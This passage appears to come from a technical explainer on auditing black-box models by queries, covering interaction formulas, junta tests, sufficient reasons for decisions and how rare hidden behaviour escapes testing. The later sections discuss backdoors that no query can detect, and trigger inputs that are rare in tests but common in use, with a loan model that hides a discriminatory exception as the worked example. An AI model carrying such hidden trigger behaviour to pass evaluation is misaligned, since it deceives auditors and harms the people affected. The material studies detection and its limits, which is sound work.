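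Only the first step calls the language model. The trees then stand in for the model and take little compute to run, and we can calculate their parity terms exactly. For example, a tree might predict 1 if "never" and "fails" are both visible and 0 otherwise. This is the AND rule from the previous section, which has four parity terms.

Trees suit functions in which large groups of interacting features contain smaller groups that also interact. To check for this pattern, Butler and colleagues took the largest terms that SPEX had found, removed one feature at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller group was also among the largest terms. The average rate was above 80% for both movie reviews and captioned images. The parity expansion itself may account for part of this. For example, a rule that requires five particular words expands into 32 parity terms, one for each subset of the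 words, so its rate would be 100%.

The method works less well without this pattern. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues combined ten random groups of five features without including any smaller groups, and the trees fitted the function poorly. A tree's first split is based on the effects of single features, but in a parity of five features, no feature has a visible effect until the other four are fixed.

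The main experiments used 20 long reviews, 50 questions from each of the two collections and 50 captioned images, with between 60 and 512 features per input. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a weighted sum of single features. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the images, including the time spent fitting the trees. For the questions, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

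Researchers with access to a network's internals can treat its components as features. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. They switched off sets of heads from the 96 in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the model by the share of 120 history questions it answered correctly. Scoring 5,000 random sets took about two and a half hours on one processor. The resulting formula was better than a weighted sum at choosing which heads to remove without losing accuracy on other questions. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the score in the last layers than in the first.

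The features can also be training examples. For an image classifier with 50,000 training images, each query requires training a new classifier on a subset of them. Using 300,000 classifiers from an earlier study, ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images whose combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Changing the wording around a question

Apart from GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, the language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open models, including newer ones such as Qwen3-8B. It used multiple-choice questions short enough that every masked version could be queried. For example, a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs has 13 words, including the options, and therefore 8,192 masked versions.

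The researchers described the scores with both AND terms and OR terms. An OR term applies if at least one word in its group is visible. With 13 words, there are 16,384 possible interactions, and the strongest 3% nearly reproduced the scores on all the masked versions. But 3% is still about 490 interactions, and a rule on nine of the 13 words never needs more than 512 AND terms, however complicated it is. A small percentage of the possible interactions can therefore still be a complicated rule.

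The interactions also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Qin and colleagues kept the question and options the same but made small changes to the surrounding prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one example, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When such a change altered the model's answer, only 3% to 7% of the strong interactions kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions reversed or changed by more than a factor of two. Larger models and models fine-tuned on example answers were less sensitive. An auditor therefore can't assume that interactions found for one prompt hold for a slightly different one, even if the answers match.

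### What a good fit on random masks establishes

A high R² on new random masks is evidence that a short formula matches the model well on average for that text. It isn't a certificate, partly because the earlier bound on the average squared error applies only if the error has a maximum size, and logits and log-probabilities have no fixed limit. The auditor can instead count the formula's misses on new masks, as in the earlier check with 299 fresh queries. The published figures are also averages over many texts, so an average R² of 0.76 doesn't guarantee a good match on any particular review.

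Random masks also rarely resemble the original text. For a 300-word review, 99.9% of them leave between about 120 and 180 words visible. Suppose the score rises by ten standard deviations when 14 particular words are all visible. On average, this happens for 1 mask in 16,384, so a test set of 10,000 masks has a 54% chance of including no such mask. A formula that ignores the effect loses only about 0.006 in R². But all 14 words are visible in the original review, so the formula would be badly wrong about the text it is meant to explain.

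The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers partly address this problem with a second test, which masks only the few features that the formula ranks as most influential and measures how much the model's output changes. On long texts, masking the features chosen by SPEX changed the output more than masking those chosen by methods without interactions. In the later experiments, which used fewer calls, SPEX kept this advantage only on the reviews, while ProxySPEX had it on all four datasets. This is good evidence that the formulas identify important words, but it doesn't test whether they leave out interactions among other words.

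To make a claim about more than one text, the auditor must sample texts as well as masks. Suppose each text has 100 features, and for each text the auditor uses 2,000 masks to fit a formula and another 1,000 to check it. If 299 random texts all pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such texts would pass the same check. This takes 897,000 model calls, and each text still has its own formula.

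### Networks trained on a known rule

Nobody knows the true number of interactions in a model that rates movie reviews, so an estimate can't be checked. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on known rules. These were randomly generated functions of yes/no inputs, each with 1 to 20 parity terms, all of the same degree, from 1 to 5.

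With 8,192 training examples, the difference between a network's error on new inputs and its error on training inputs grew faster than linearly with the function's degree, and more steeply for functions with more terms. Lintilhac and Shaikh prove a bound on the error that depends on the degree and the number of terms, and show that property testing can estimate both efficiently. Testing degree or sparsity therefore helps predict how well a network that learns functions like these will handle new inputs.

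A trained network only approximates the rule it learns, so an exact count of its terms can be misleading. Suppose a network with 20 inputs has learned a rule with 20 parity terms, and its errors amount to 1% of the variance. If these errors are spread over all 1,048,576 possible parity terms, as they may be, the network has about a million non-zero terms, although 20 of them explain 99% of the variance in its output.

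A test of degree for such a network can allow for small errors by using a threshold. To check whether the network's output has degree at most 4, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random input and assign each of the 20 features at random to one of five blocks.
2. Query the 32 inputs that result from reversing every possible combination of whole blocks.
3. Add the outputs for which the number of reversed blocks is even, and subtract the others.

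A parity term contributes to the result only if each of the five blocks contains an odd number of its features. A term with four or fewer features can't fill every block, so the result is exactly zero for any function of degree at most 4. A term with five features contributes if each feature lands in a different block, which has probability 120/3,125, or 3.8%. If the function has a single such term, 77 repetitions (2,464 queries) detect it with 95% probability.

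A trained network will almost never give exactly zero. But if every output is within 0.1 of some degree-4 function, the 32 errors add up to at most 3.2. A five-feature term with a weight of 1 would contribute 32, so the auditor can set the threshold at 16. A result above 16 still proves that every degree-4 function differs from the network by more than 0.1 on at least one input.

### Random answers

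Junta tests assume that the same input always gets the same output. Chatbots usually choose their words at random, weighted by probability, so their answers can vary. GPT-4o mini gave one answer to the altered trolley problem 92.1% of the time. If a model does this and gives the opposite answer the rest of the time, two answers to the same question differ 14.6% of the time. An independence test with 300 pairs would then show about 44 changes even if the redrawn features had no effect.

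The auditor can avoid this randomness if the system reports the probabilities of its possible answers. For the trolley problem, Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the score. To get a yes/no output, the auditor can record whether this score is above zero, and the junta test works as before.

Setting a threshold for the change between two inputs is less reliable. Suppose the auditor looks for changes of more than 10 points, and the scores of two inputs differ by 20. The difference might come from 200 features that each contribute 0.1 points. A binary search would end at one of them, even though that feature alone changes the score by only 0.1 points.

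An auditor who sees only the model's answers can get a nearly fixed output by repeating each query and taking the majority. If the model gives its preferred answer 92.1% of the time on every input, 17 calls per query keep the chance of any wrong majority among the junta test's 5,808 queries below 1%. The audit then takes up to 98,736 calls. Inputs on which the model has almost no preference need many more calls per query. If it approves 51% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the correct majority with 95% confidence only after 14,979 calls. If such inputs are rare, the auditor can treat them as exceptions and use a tolerant test.

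An auditor can check a named set of features without taking majorities, by comparing how often answers differ after submitting the same input twice with how often they differ after redrawing the set. For yes/no answers, the second rate exceeds the first by the average squared change in the probability of a yes. If the first rate is 14.6%, measuring the excess to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 pairs of each kind, compared with the 300 pairs that can rule out a 1% influence when the same input always gets the same answer. Squaring also makes moderate effects hard to detect, since a change of ten percentage points in every applicant's chance of approval raises the rate by only one point.

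## Can queries certify the reasons for a single decision?

A model that uses hundreds of features may still decide each case by a few of them. Suppose a lender's model first checks whether the applicant owns a home. If so, it approves the application unless the applicant has missed a payment. If not, it approves only if the applicant has a permanent job. This decision tree has three relevant features, but the values of two are enough to determine each decision. A tree that checks nine features in a row, with a different feature at every branching point, uses 511 features in total, but nine values are enough to determine each decision.

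### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of an applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Every decision of a k-junta has a sufficient reason of at most k features, because the values of the relevant features are enough to fix it. The trees show that a model can have sufficient reasons this short for every decision without being a k-junta, so a lender whose model fails a junta test may still be able to give each applicant a short reason.

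One decision can have several sufficient reasons. If an applicant has a home, a job and no missed payments, then having a home and no missed payments is a sufficient reason in the small tree. Having a job and no missed payments is another, because the tree then approves whatever the answer to the first question is.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and meet at least one further condition, such as having high grades or coming from a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. Her exam result and grades together are a sufficient reason for admitting her, so she would get in wherever she came from. But her exam result and hometown together are also a sufficient reason, which proves that the model uses hometowns.

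The proof works for any reason from which no feature can be dropped. Without the hometown, the rest of the reason doesn't guarantee the decision, so some input matches Susan on those remaining features but is rejected. Changing only that input's hometown to Susan's makes it match the whole reason and reverses the decision, so the inputs before and after the change form a distinguishing pair. An auditor who sees only the first reason learns nothing about hometowns, so a reason that omits a protected feature doesn't show that the model ignores that feature.

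### Finding a reason with queries alone

Suppose the lender supplies a five-feature reason for one decision. The auditor can keep those five values, set each of the other 995 features by coin toss, and see whether the decision changes. Proving that it never changes would normally take 2⁹⁹⁵ queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *The Query Complexity of Certification* by assuming that every decision of the model has a reason of at most k features.

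Under this assumption, each redraw exposes a false reason with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. If the reason is false, some input that agrees with it gets the opposite decision. That decision has its own reason of at most k features, and a redraw matches the input on those features with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 5, 95 redraws without a change establish with 95% confidence that the reason has no exceptions. For k = 20, the auditor needs 3.1 million redraws.

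Queries can't confirm the assumption itself. If the model follows a five-feature rule except at one input, any reason for the decision at that input must contain at least 995 features.

Finding a reason is harder than checking one. Blanc and colleagues prove that finding one takes at least on the order of 2ᵏ + k log n queries. The second term comes from having to name k features out of n. The first comes from a model that approves only applicants with one particular combination of answers to k hidden questions. For a denied applicant, any one of the k answers that doesn't fit is a reason. But until the auditor happens to query an approved input, the outputs reveal almost nothing about which questions matter. If k = 10, the chance that 100 queries include an approved input is at most 9.8%. If they don't, a guess of ten questions out of 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of including a hidden one.

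A simple algorithm also works for any model that meets the assumption. The auditor queries random inputs and rules out a set of k features whenever an input matches the applicant on all of them but gets the other decision. Any set not ruled out after enough queries is probably a reason. Blanc and colleagues put the number of queries at about 2ᵏ k log n, which would nearly match the lower bound and come to about 1,030 for the loan model.

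However, the proof leaves out a factor of 2⁻ᵏ, the probability that a random input agrees with the applicant on a given set. Only inputs that agree on the set can rule it out. In the hard case, the chance of ruling out a set that contains none of the hidden features is therefore 4⁻ᵏ, not 2⁻ᵏ, and the argument supports a bound of about 4ᵏ k log n, or 33,500 queries for the loan model.

### Models in which a yes never hurts

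A model is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never turns an approval into a denial. For such a model, the auditor can check a reason for an approval with a single query, by setting every feature outside the reason to no. If the model still approves, it will approve under every other setting of those features too. To check a reason for a denial, the auditor sets those features to yes instead and sees whether the model still denies.

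Monotonicity also means that an auditor can stop once no feature can be dropped from a reason. Suppose a set of yeses is a reason for an approval and no feature can be dropped from it. For an applicant who answers yes to exactly these questions, the shortest reason for approval uses only yeses, so it lies within the set. Since nothing can be dropped, it is the whole set. The set therefore has at most k features if every decision has a reason of at most k features.

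This fails for other models. In the earlier model where six features select one of 64 address features, seven features are enough to settle any one decision. But if an applicant answers yes to all 64 address questions, those 64 answers are also a reason, and none of them can be dropped. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses functions of this kind to show that removing features one by one can end at a reason exponentially longer than necessary.

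For monotone models, a classic algorithm by Dana Angluin removes features one by one and takes about n queries. No method that changes only one feature at a time can do much better. If the model depends only on a single unknown feature and the applicant answered yes to everything, each query changes at most one new answer to no.

*The Query Complexity of Certification* gives an algorithm that needs only O(k⁸ log n) queries. It starts with no features and adds influential ones:

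1. Find the share of yeses at which the model approves half of all random applicants.
2. At that share, find the feature with the most influence on the decision and fix it, at no if the share is at least half and otherwise at yes.
3. Repeat until the decision no longer changes. The fixed features are a reason for some decision, though not necessarily the applicant's.
4. Give these features the applicant's values instead, and start again with the rest until the applicant's decision is settled. Then trim the list with Angluin's algorithm.

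Step 4 needs at most 2k rounds because every reason for an approval shares a feature with every reason for a denial. Otherwise a single applicant could satisfy both. Each round therefore shortens the reasons that remain on one side.

*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) gives a much simpler method. Suppose a model approves applicants if features 2 and 5 are both yes, or if features 3 and 7 are both yes. An applicant has a yes for all eight features. The auditor uses binary search to find the smallest number of features, counting from feature 1, that can stay at yes and still get approval when the rest are set to no. The first four are too few and the first five are enough, so feature 5 goes on the list. The auditor then keeps feature 5 at yes and repeats the search among features 1 to 4, which adds feature 2. Features 2 and 5 are enough for approval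 by themselves, so the search ends.

No listed feature can be dropped, because the search showed that the approval fails without it, even with all the earlier yeses in place. The list therefore has at most k features. Finding each one takes about log₂ n + 1 queries, so the total matches the lower bound of k log n up to a constant factor.

| Model and method | Order of queries | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
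| Any model with short reasons, random inputs | 4ᵏ k log n | 33,500 | 108 trillion |
| Monotone, Angluin | n | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monotone, Blanc and colleagues | k⁸ log n | 3.9 million | 260 billion |
| Monotone, Gupta and Manoj | k log n | 55 | 220 |

The figures are for 1,000 features. The first row allows a 5% chance of error, and the third leaves out constant factors. The auditor must be able to choose the inputs, because an auditor with only random examples can need on the order of 2ᵏ of them, even for a monotone model. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) also gives methods that only need to run the model and that take time polynomial in the number of features.

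The method finds a reason no longer than the worst case for the model, but this applicant may have a shorter one. Gupta and Manoj describe a monotone model that approves anyone with more than k yeses, denies anyone with fewer than k, and approves only one particular combination of exactly k. For an applicant who answered yes to everything, any k + 1 features are a reason. Finding the only reason with k features, which is one feature shorter, can require testing half of all combinations of that size, or 4.1 trillion queries for k = 5.

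### Reasons that almost always hold

Without assumptions about the model, the auditor can test whether a reason fixes the decision with high probability when the other features are redrawn. If the decision stays the same in all of 299 redraws, the auditor can be 95% confident that it changes for less than 1% of the settings of the other features.

Such reasons can be much shorter than exact ones, but they may not be informative. If a model approves only 1 input in 1,024, a reason with no features has an error of 0.1% for every denial. An applicant would learn from it only that the model denies almost everyone.

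The auditor still has to find the features. A popular heuristic called anchors repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the probability of the same decision. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* points out that this fails if the decision depends on whether exactly one of two features is yes. Fixing either one alone leaves the probability at 50%, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature, so the heuristic may add all 998 irrelevant features first.

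The paper's algorithm, by Blanc, Lange and Tan, uses noise sensitivity, the probability that the decision changes when each feature is redrawn with a small probability p. In the same example with p = 10%, the noise sensitivity is 9.5%. Fixing one of the two features lowers it to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged. The algorithm chooses the feature that lowers noise sensitivity most when fixed, averaging over fixing it to yes and to no. It then sets that feature to the applicant's value and repeats. These steps follow one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, so the algorithm doesn't have to build the whole tree, which might be too large.

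*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* proves that, for all but a share δ of inputs, the algorithm returns a reason with error at most ε. The length of the reason is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average length of the shortest exact reasons, and the number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and n. The guarantee allows exceptions because the tree may approximate the model badly on a few paths. The share δ is measured over inputs whose features are set by coin tosses, so real applicants might all be exceptions.

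For an average length of 5 and ε = δ = 10%, the proof's polynomial bound on the length of a reason is about 10⁶¹ features, ignoring constants. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about the length of reasons for the loan model, but the auditor can use fresh redraws to check any reason the algorithm returns.

*Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees* (Lange, 2025) extends the approach to find the nearest input that gets a different decision. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features that must change, and Lange proves that this is essentially unavoidable.

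*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) explains that finding a reason with no superfluous features is NP-hard even for decision trees, which anyone can read, if the reason only has to hold with a given probability. One obstacle is that adding a feature can make a reason less likely to hold. Suppose a model approves anyone with a home or a job, and an applicant has only a job. With nothing fixed, 75% of inputs get approved. Fixing "no home" lowers this to 50%, and also fixing "has a job" raises it to 100%.

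The difficulty disappears if the auditor wants one set of features that predicts decisions well on average over a whole dataset. Adding features to such a set never makes it worse. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any black-box model and a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a set from which no feature can be dropped in polynomial time. When coin tosses determine the inputs, the set's average predictive score is 1 minus the influence of all the other features, which is the quantity the junta test checks.

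### What access to the model's structure adds

Everything above requires only the model's outputs, apart from the assumptions about short reasons and monotonicity. An auditor who has the code can overcome the difficulty of the hidden combination by using a solver for logical formulas to find an approved input directly. *Certification with an NP oracle* uses such a solver to find a reason of length O(k⁵) for any model in polynomial time, not counting the solver's own time. For k = 5, k⁵ is 3,125, so the bound is only useful for models with many more features than that.

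In some models, even the shortest reason is easy to find. In a neural additive model, the score is a sum of small neural networks that each take one feature, and the lender approves if the total reaches a cutoff. Suppose an applicant is 30 points above the cutoff, and changing each of five features could lower the score by at most 25, 20, 10, 5 and 5 points. Fixing the first two leaves a possible loss of 20 points, so they are a sufficient reason. Fixing only one leaves a possible loss of at least 40, so no shorter reason exists. An auditor who frees features in a poor order may start with the 25-point feature and one 5-point feature. This uses up the 30 points and leaves a reason with three features.

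If the features are yes/no and the auditor sees the score, 1,001 queries reveal every possible loss exactly. With numerical features, the largest loss may occur at a value the auditor didn't try. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a verifier, a program that reads a network's weights and proves limits on its output over a range of inputs. Once the features are ranked by their possible losses, finding the shortest reason takes on the order of log n verifier calls on the full model, where n is the number of features.

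They also tried replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per decision instead of 2 to 5 minutes, but only 31% of the resulting reasons were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on another. Even the verified reasons hold only if the other features stay within a set distance of the applicant's values.

Additive models can't represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows each network in the sum to take a group of features. It proves that finding the shortest sufficient reason is then as hard as for general neural networks, even if the groups have a fixed maximum size. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier calls must grow exponentially in the worst case.

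The difficulty arises when groups share features. Suppose one part of the score uses features 1 and 2, another uses features 2 and 3, and the auditor fixes features 1 and 3. The parts contribute −2 and 3 points if feature 2 is no, and 3 and −2 if it is yes. The total is 1 either way, which is above the cutoff of zero, so the two fixed features are a sufficient reason for approval. But adding up the worst case for each part gives −4, which is below the cutoff even though denial is impossible.

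Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to accept only reasons that pass the stricter calculation, in which a shared feature may take a different value in each part. Every such reason is valid, but it may be longer than necessary. The other is to keep the ordinary definition and merge all groups that share features, directly or through a chain of other groups. If every merged group is small, the auditor can calculate each group's possible losses for each choice of fixed features, and an optimisation program then picks the shortest reason. The number of rounds of verifier and optimiser calls grows linearly with the size of the model's description.

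The merging method gave shorter reasons on average than dropping features one at a time, in tests on nine tabular datasets with networks that took at most two features each. On the home-loan dataset HELOC, its reasons contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of the simpler method. The merging method was the fastest on seven of the nine datasets, but took about 12 minutes per decision on HELOC. The stricter definition gave the shortest reasons on only four datasets.

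For merging to work, the interactions must be few and fall into separate clusters. The lender's earlier claim of 200 five-feature terms could describe 200 separate groups of five, which would be easy to handle. But if the terms were random sets of five features, merging them would typically put more than 600 of the 1,000 features into one group.

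## What can a model that passes the test still hide?

Suppose the loan model approves anyone with at least three yeses among five particular features, except that it denies every woman who gives one particular combination of answers to 17 other questions. One input in 131,072 has this combination. Half of those inputs describe men, and the five-feature rule already denies half of the women, so the model departs from the rule on 1 input in 524,288.

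The adaptive junta test makes about 1,040 queries to such a model and has at most a 0.8% chance of querying an input with the combination, so the model almost always passes. The certificate is correct, since the model differs from a five-feature rule on well under 1% of inputs. But a model can meet a certificate with tolerance ε and still use any feature, in any way, on up to a fraction ε of inputs.

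### How rare an exception can queries find?

If the lender picked the combination at random, so that any given input has it with probability ε (here 1/131,072), an auditor who makes m queries finds the exception with probability at most mε, however the queries are chosen. Once the auditor's random choices are fixed, auditing a model without the exception produces a fixed list of m inputs. Auditing the model with the exception produces the same inputs until one has the combination, because the two models' outputs are identical until then. The audit can therefore find the exception only if one of the m listed inputs has the combination. Each has it with probability ε, so the chance that at least one does is at most mε.

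This limit also holds for adaptive queries, so an auditor who can't guess where to look needs at least 0.95/ε queries to have a 95% chance of finding the exception. Random inputs need ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε, so a better method could reduce the number of queries by a factor of about three at most. An auditor who can guess where to look, as with the suspected district in an earlier example, can need far fewer queries.

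The table gives the number of random queries needed for 95% confidence, assuming the auditor recognises any exception they see. The last two columns give the average number of exceptions if the model departs from its rule on exactly the given share of inputs, both in the test and in use.

| Share of inputs that are exceptions | Queries for 95% confidence | Exceptions per million loan applications | Exceptions per billion chatbot messages |
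|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 | 1 |

A test small enough to be practical for a model with a thousand users can miss a great many exceptions in one with a billion. To bring the expected number of exceptions below one, the auditor has to make about three times as many queries as the model will receive in use.

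Knowing that the model is small doesn't help either. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that distinguishing a model with no errors from one with M errors among 2ⁿ possible inputs takes on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries, even if the evaluator knows that the model is a logic circuit of limited size. This is the 1/ε limit again. The number of queries can far exceed the number of bits in the model's description. In the loan model, the exception for 17 answers takes a line or two of code, but finding it with 95% confidence takes at least 124,000 queries.

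### Behaviour that is rare in testing but common in use

The table's last two columns no longer apply if the exceptions are more common when the model is in use than in the test. For example, the 17 answers might describe a typical resident of a housing estate where the lender later opens a branch.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this situation for AI systems in general. A model behaves safely except on certain inputs, called triggers, which make up a share ε of test inputs but a larger share δ of inputs in use. Examples are a language model tested on almost no toxic language, though some of its users write mostly that, and a self-driving car rarely tested in snow but bought by someone who lives where it snows often.

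The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference between its average loss on triggers and on other inputs. For an evaluator who draws m random test inputs, the paper proves that the expected error of any estimate, for either a safe model or an unsafe one, is at least:

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the test inputs is a trigger. In that case, the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models and must give the same estimate for both. Since the true values differ by δL, the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. This argument gives a bound of (δL/2) · (1 − ε)ᵐ, twice as large as the one in the paper.

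For example, suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, and the unsafe model does harm on every trigger and on no other input. An evaluator with 1,000 test inputs has a 90% chance of seeing no trigger, so the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points for one of the models. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported a harm rate of 5% would be wrong by 5 points, so the 1,000 tests help very little. With 30,000 tests, the evaluator would probably see a trigger, but still wouldn't know how common triggers are in use.

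An adaptive evaluator can choose any input, including ones that never occur in the test set. The bound for this case is (εL/4) · (1 − mε), which depends on ε instead of δ. In the same example it is 0.002 percentage points, about a thousandth of the bound for random test inputs. The proof places the triggers at random after fixing the inputs that occur in use, so on average triggers make up a share ε of those inputs too. So it doesn't show that an evaluator who chooses inputs freely can miss a behaviour that is common in use. Srivastava's online abstract gives a larger bound for this case, δL/16, but the paper's proof doesn't support it.

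However, an adaptive evaluator who doesn't know what real inputs look like can miss a common behaviour, as in the earlier example of a model that follows a different rule on all real applications.

The theorems make the strong assumption that the safe and unsafe models give identical outputs on every input that is not a trigger, and completely different outputs on triggers. They also assume that the evaluator has no inputs from actual use. If an unsafe model also behaves slightly oddly on other inputs, an evaluator may detect it much sooner.

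The bounds also describe the worst case. They prove that some model can defeat any given number of tests, but they don't show how often trained models behave like this, as Srivastava acknowledges. The paper's two examples, snow and toxic language, are easier to test for than its theorems suggest, because these triggers aren't placed at random, so a tester could think of them and include them.

Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the environments in which people will use a model, such as dry roads, rain and snow, and wants to measure its average performance in each. If the environments have nothing in common, ten of them take about ten times as many tests as one. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw a single sample from a mixture of them and weight each result differently for each environment. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the most unusual environment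 differs from the mixture, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no auditor with realistic computing power can detect through queries alone.

### What one example can reveal

An auditor who has an example of the hidden behaviour can skip most of the queries needed to find it. Suppose a woman with the 17 answers complains that the lender denied her application although she meets three of the five conditions. The auditor resubmits her application 1,000 times, reversing a different feature each time. The model approves her when the auditor reverses her sex or any of the 17 answers, because each of these changes takes her out of the exceptional group. The 1,000 queries therefore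 prove that at least 18 features matter besides the five in the rule, including sex. Without the complaint, the auditor would need about half a million random queries on average to find such a case.

A complaint like this depends on luck. But if the rare behaviour produces an output that nothing else does, the owner's records may contain many examples of it. Suppose the lender also uses a model that flags applications as suspected fraud, and states that the flag depends on at most 20 features. The model flags only applicants who give one particular combination of answers to 16 yes-or-no questions, which is 1 input in 65,536.

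The ordinary junta test is almost useless here. With k = 20 and a 1% tolerance, it stops after 605 pairs of queries without a change in the model's output. These 1,210 queries have at most a 1.8% chance of including a flagged input, so the test nearly always accepts without finding any relevant feature. It would also nearly always accept if the flag depended on hundreds of features.

### Measuring distance on the scale of the rare outcome

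Chen, De and colleagues introduced relative-error testing for this kind of model in *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024). Their example is a search for drugs, in which very few candidate molecules have the desired property. Relative distance is the number of inputs on which a rule and the model disagree, divided by the number the model flags. A rule that adds a seventeenth condition to the fraud model's 16 misses half of the inputs the model flags, so its distance is 50%. A rule that drops one of the 16 conditions flags twice as many inputs as the model, so its distance is 100%.

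The auditor can also draw flagged inputs at random. Without these draws, the auditor would need an ordinary test with a much smaller tolerance, which takes about 1/p times as many queries if the model flags a share p of inputs. For the fraud model, 1/p is 65,536.

For a model with 1,000 features, a simple version of the junta tester by Chen and colleagues is the adaptive junta test with one change, which is that every pair starts from a random flagged input. The auditor redraws the unlisted features in a copy of this input and starts a binary search if the copy loses its flag. To see why this works, fix the values of the listed features and let p now be the share of settings of the other features for which the model flags the input. A random flagged input has these listed values with probability proportional to p, and redrawing the other features removes the flag with probability 1 − p. Over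 all values of the listed features, this gives:

- probability of losing the flag = average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of p
- relative distance from the best rule on the listed features = average of min(p, 1 − p) ÷ average of p

Since min(p, 1 − p) is at most 2p(1 − p), the probability of losing the flag is at least half the relative distance. So if every 20-feature rule is more than 1% away from the model, redrawing the unlisted features removes the flag in more than 0.5% of cases, whichever features are on the list.

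For 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1,209 examples in a row without a change. The audit takes at most about 25,600 queries and 25,400 flagged examples. The number of queries is almost the same as for the ordinary test, because each example needs twice as many attempts but each attempt takes only one query, since the model's output on the original is already known. For the fraud model, the auditor finds all 16 features from about 18 examples on average, and the whole audit takes about 1,390 queries. The test has one-sided error, so a rejection proves that more than 20 features are relevant.

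The full tester by Chen and colleagues closely follows Bshouty's distribution-free test, with the same 2k² random blocks and two-sided error. In a final test, it redraws everything in the listed blocks except the relevant features. It uses on the order of (k/ε) log(k/ε) queries and examples, compared with the earlier bound of 2ᵏ/ε. For k = 20 and a 1% tolerance, that is about 22,000 instead of 105 million, ignoring constants.

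Starting from flagged inputs differs from distribution-free testing in what the auditor must rule out. A rule that flags everyone agrees with the model on every flagged example, but its relative distance from the model is very large. For the same reason, the auditor has to redraw the unlisted features at random instead of filling in fixed values. If the fixed values were the 16 suspicious answers, every copy would stay flagged, and the test would accept without listing any features.

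### Which claims about rare outcomes are easy to test?

Relative-error testing is never much easier than ordinary testing, and for some claims it is much harder. The table gives the order of the number of queries and examples for both, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the case of the weighted score:

| Claim about when the model flags an input | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
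| At most k features matter | k/ε | k/ε |
| Every condition on one list must hold | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| A decision tree of size k decides | k/ε | k²/ε |
| One of s lists of conditions must hold | s/ε | polynomial in s and 1/ε |
| A weighted score must pass a cutoff | polynomial in 1/ε | at least log n |
| Changing a no to a yes never removes a flag | at most √n/ε² | between n^(2/3) and n/ε |

The second row matters for fraud flags and similar alarms, which may require dozens of conditions to hold at once. Such a rule is not a k-junta for any small k, but the tester in *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025) can check that it is a single list of conditions. The number of queries doesn't depend on the list's length. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* extends this to s lists by grouping lists that share most of their conditions. An input flagged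 by one group fails many of the conditions in every other group, so the auditor can treat each group almost as a separate model.

*Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves the main negative result, shown in the fifth row. An ordinary test of whether a model applies a cutoff to a weighted score needs a number of queries that doesn't depend on n, the number of features, but a relative-error test needs more queries as n grows. The lower bound grows roughly as log n, and log₂ n is only about 10 for 1,000 features, so this bound alone wouldn't stop an auditor.

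### Where the examples could come from

A lender usually records the applications it has flagged. A chatbot's operator may log the requests the model refused, and a fault detector's operator may log its alarms. An auditor can use such records only if the owner hands over the complete set or someone else collected them.

The theorem also assumes that the auditor samples uniformly from all flagged inputs, most of which don't describe a real person, while a log contains real applicants. A rejection based on logged cases is still valid, because the pairs of inputs still prove that too many features are relevant, but an acceptance no longer has the same guarantee.

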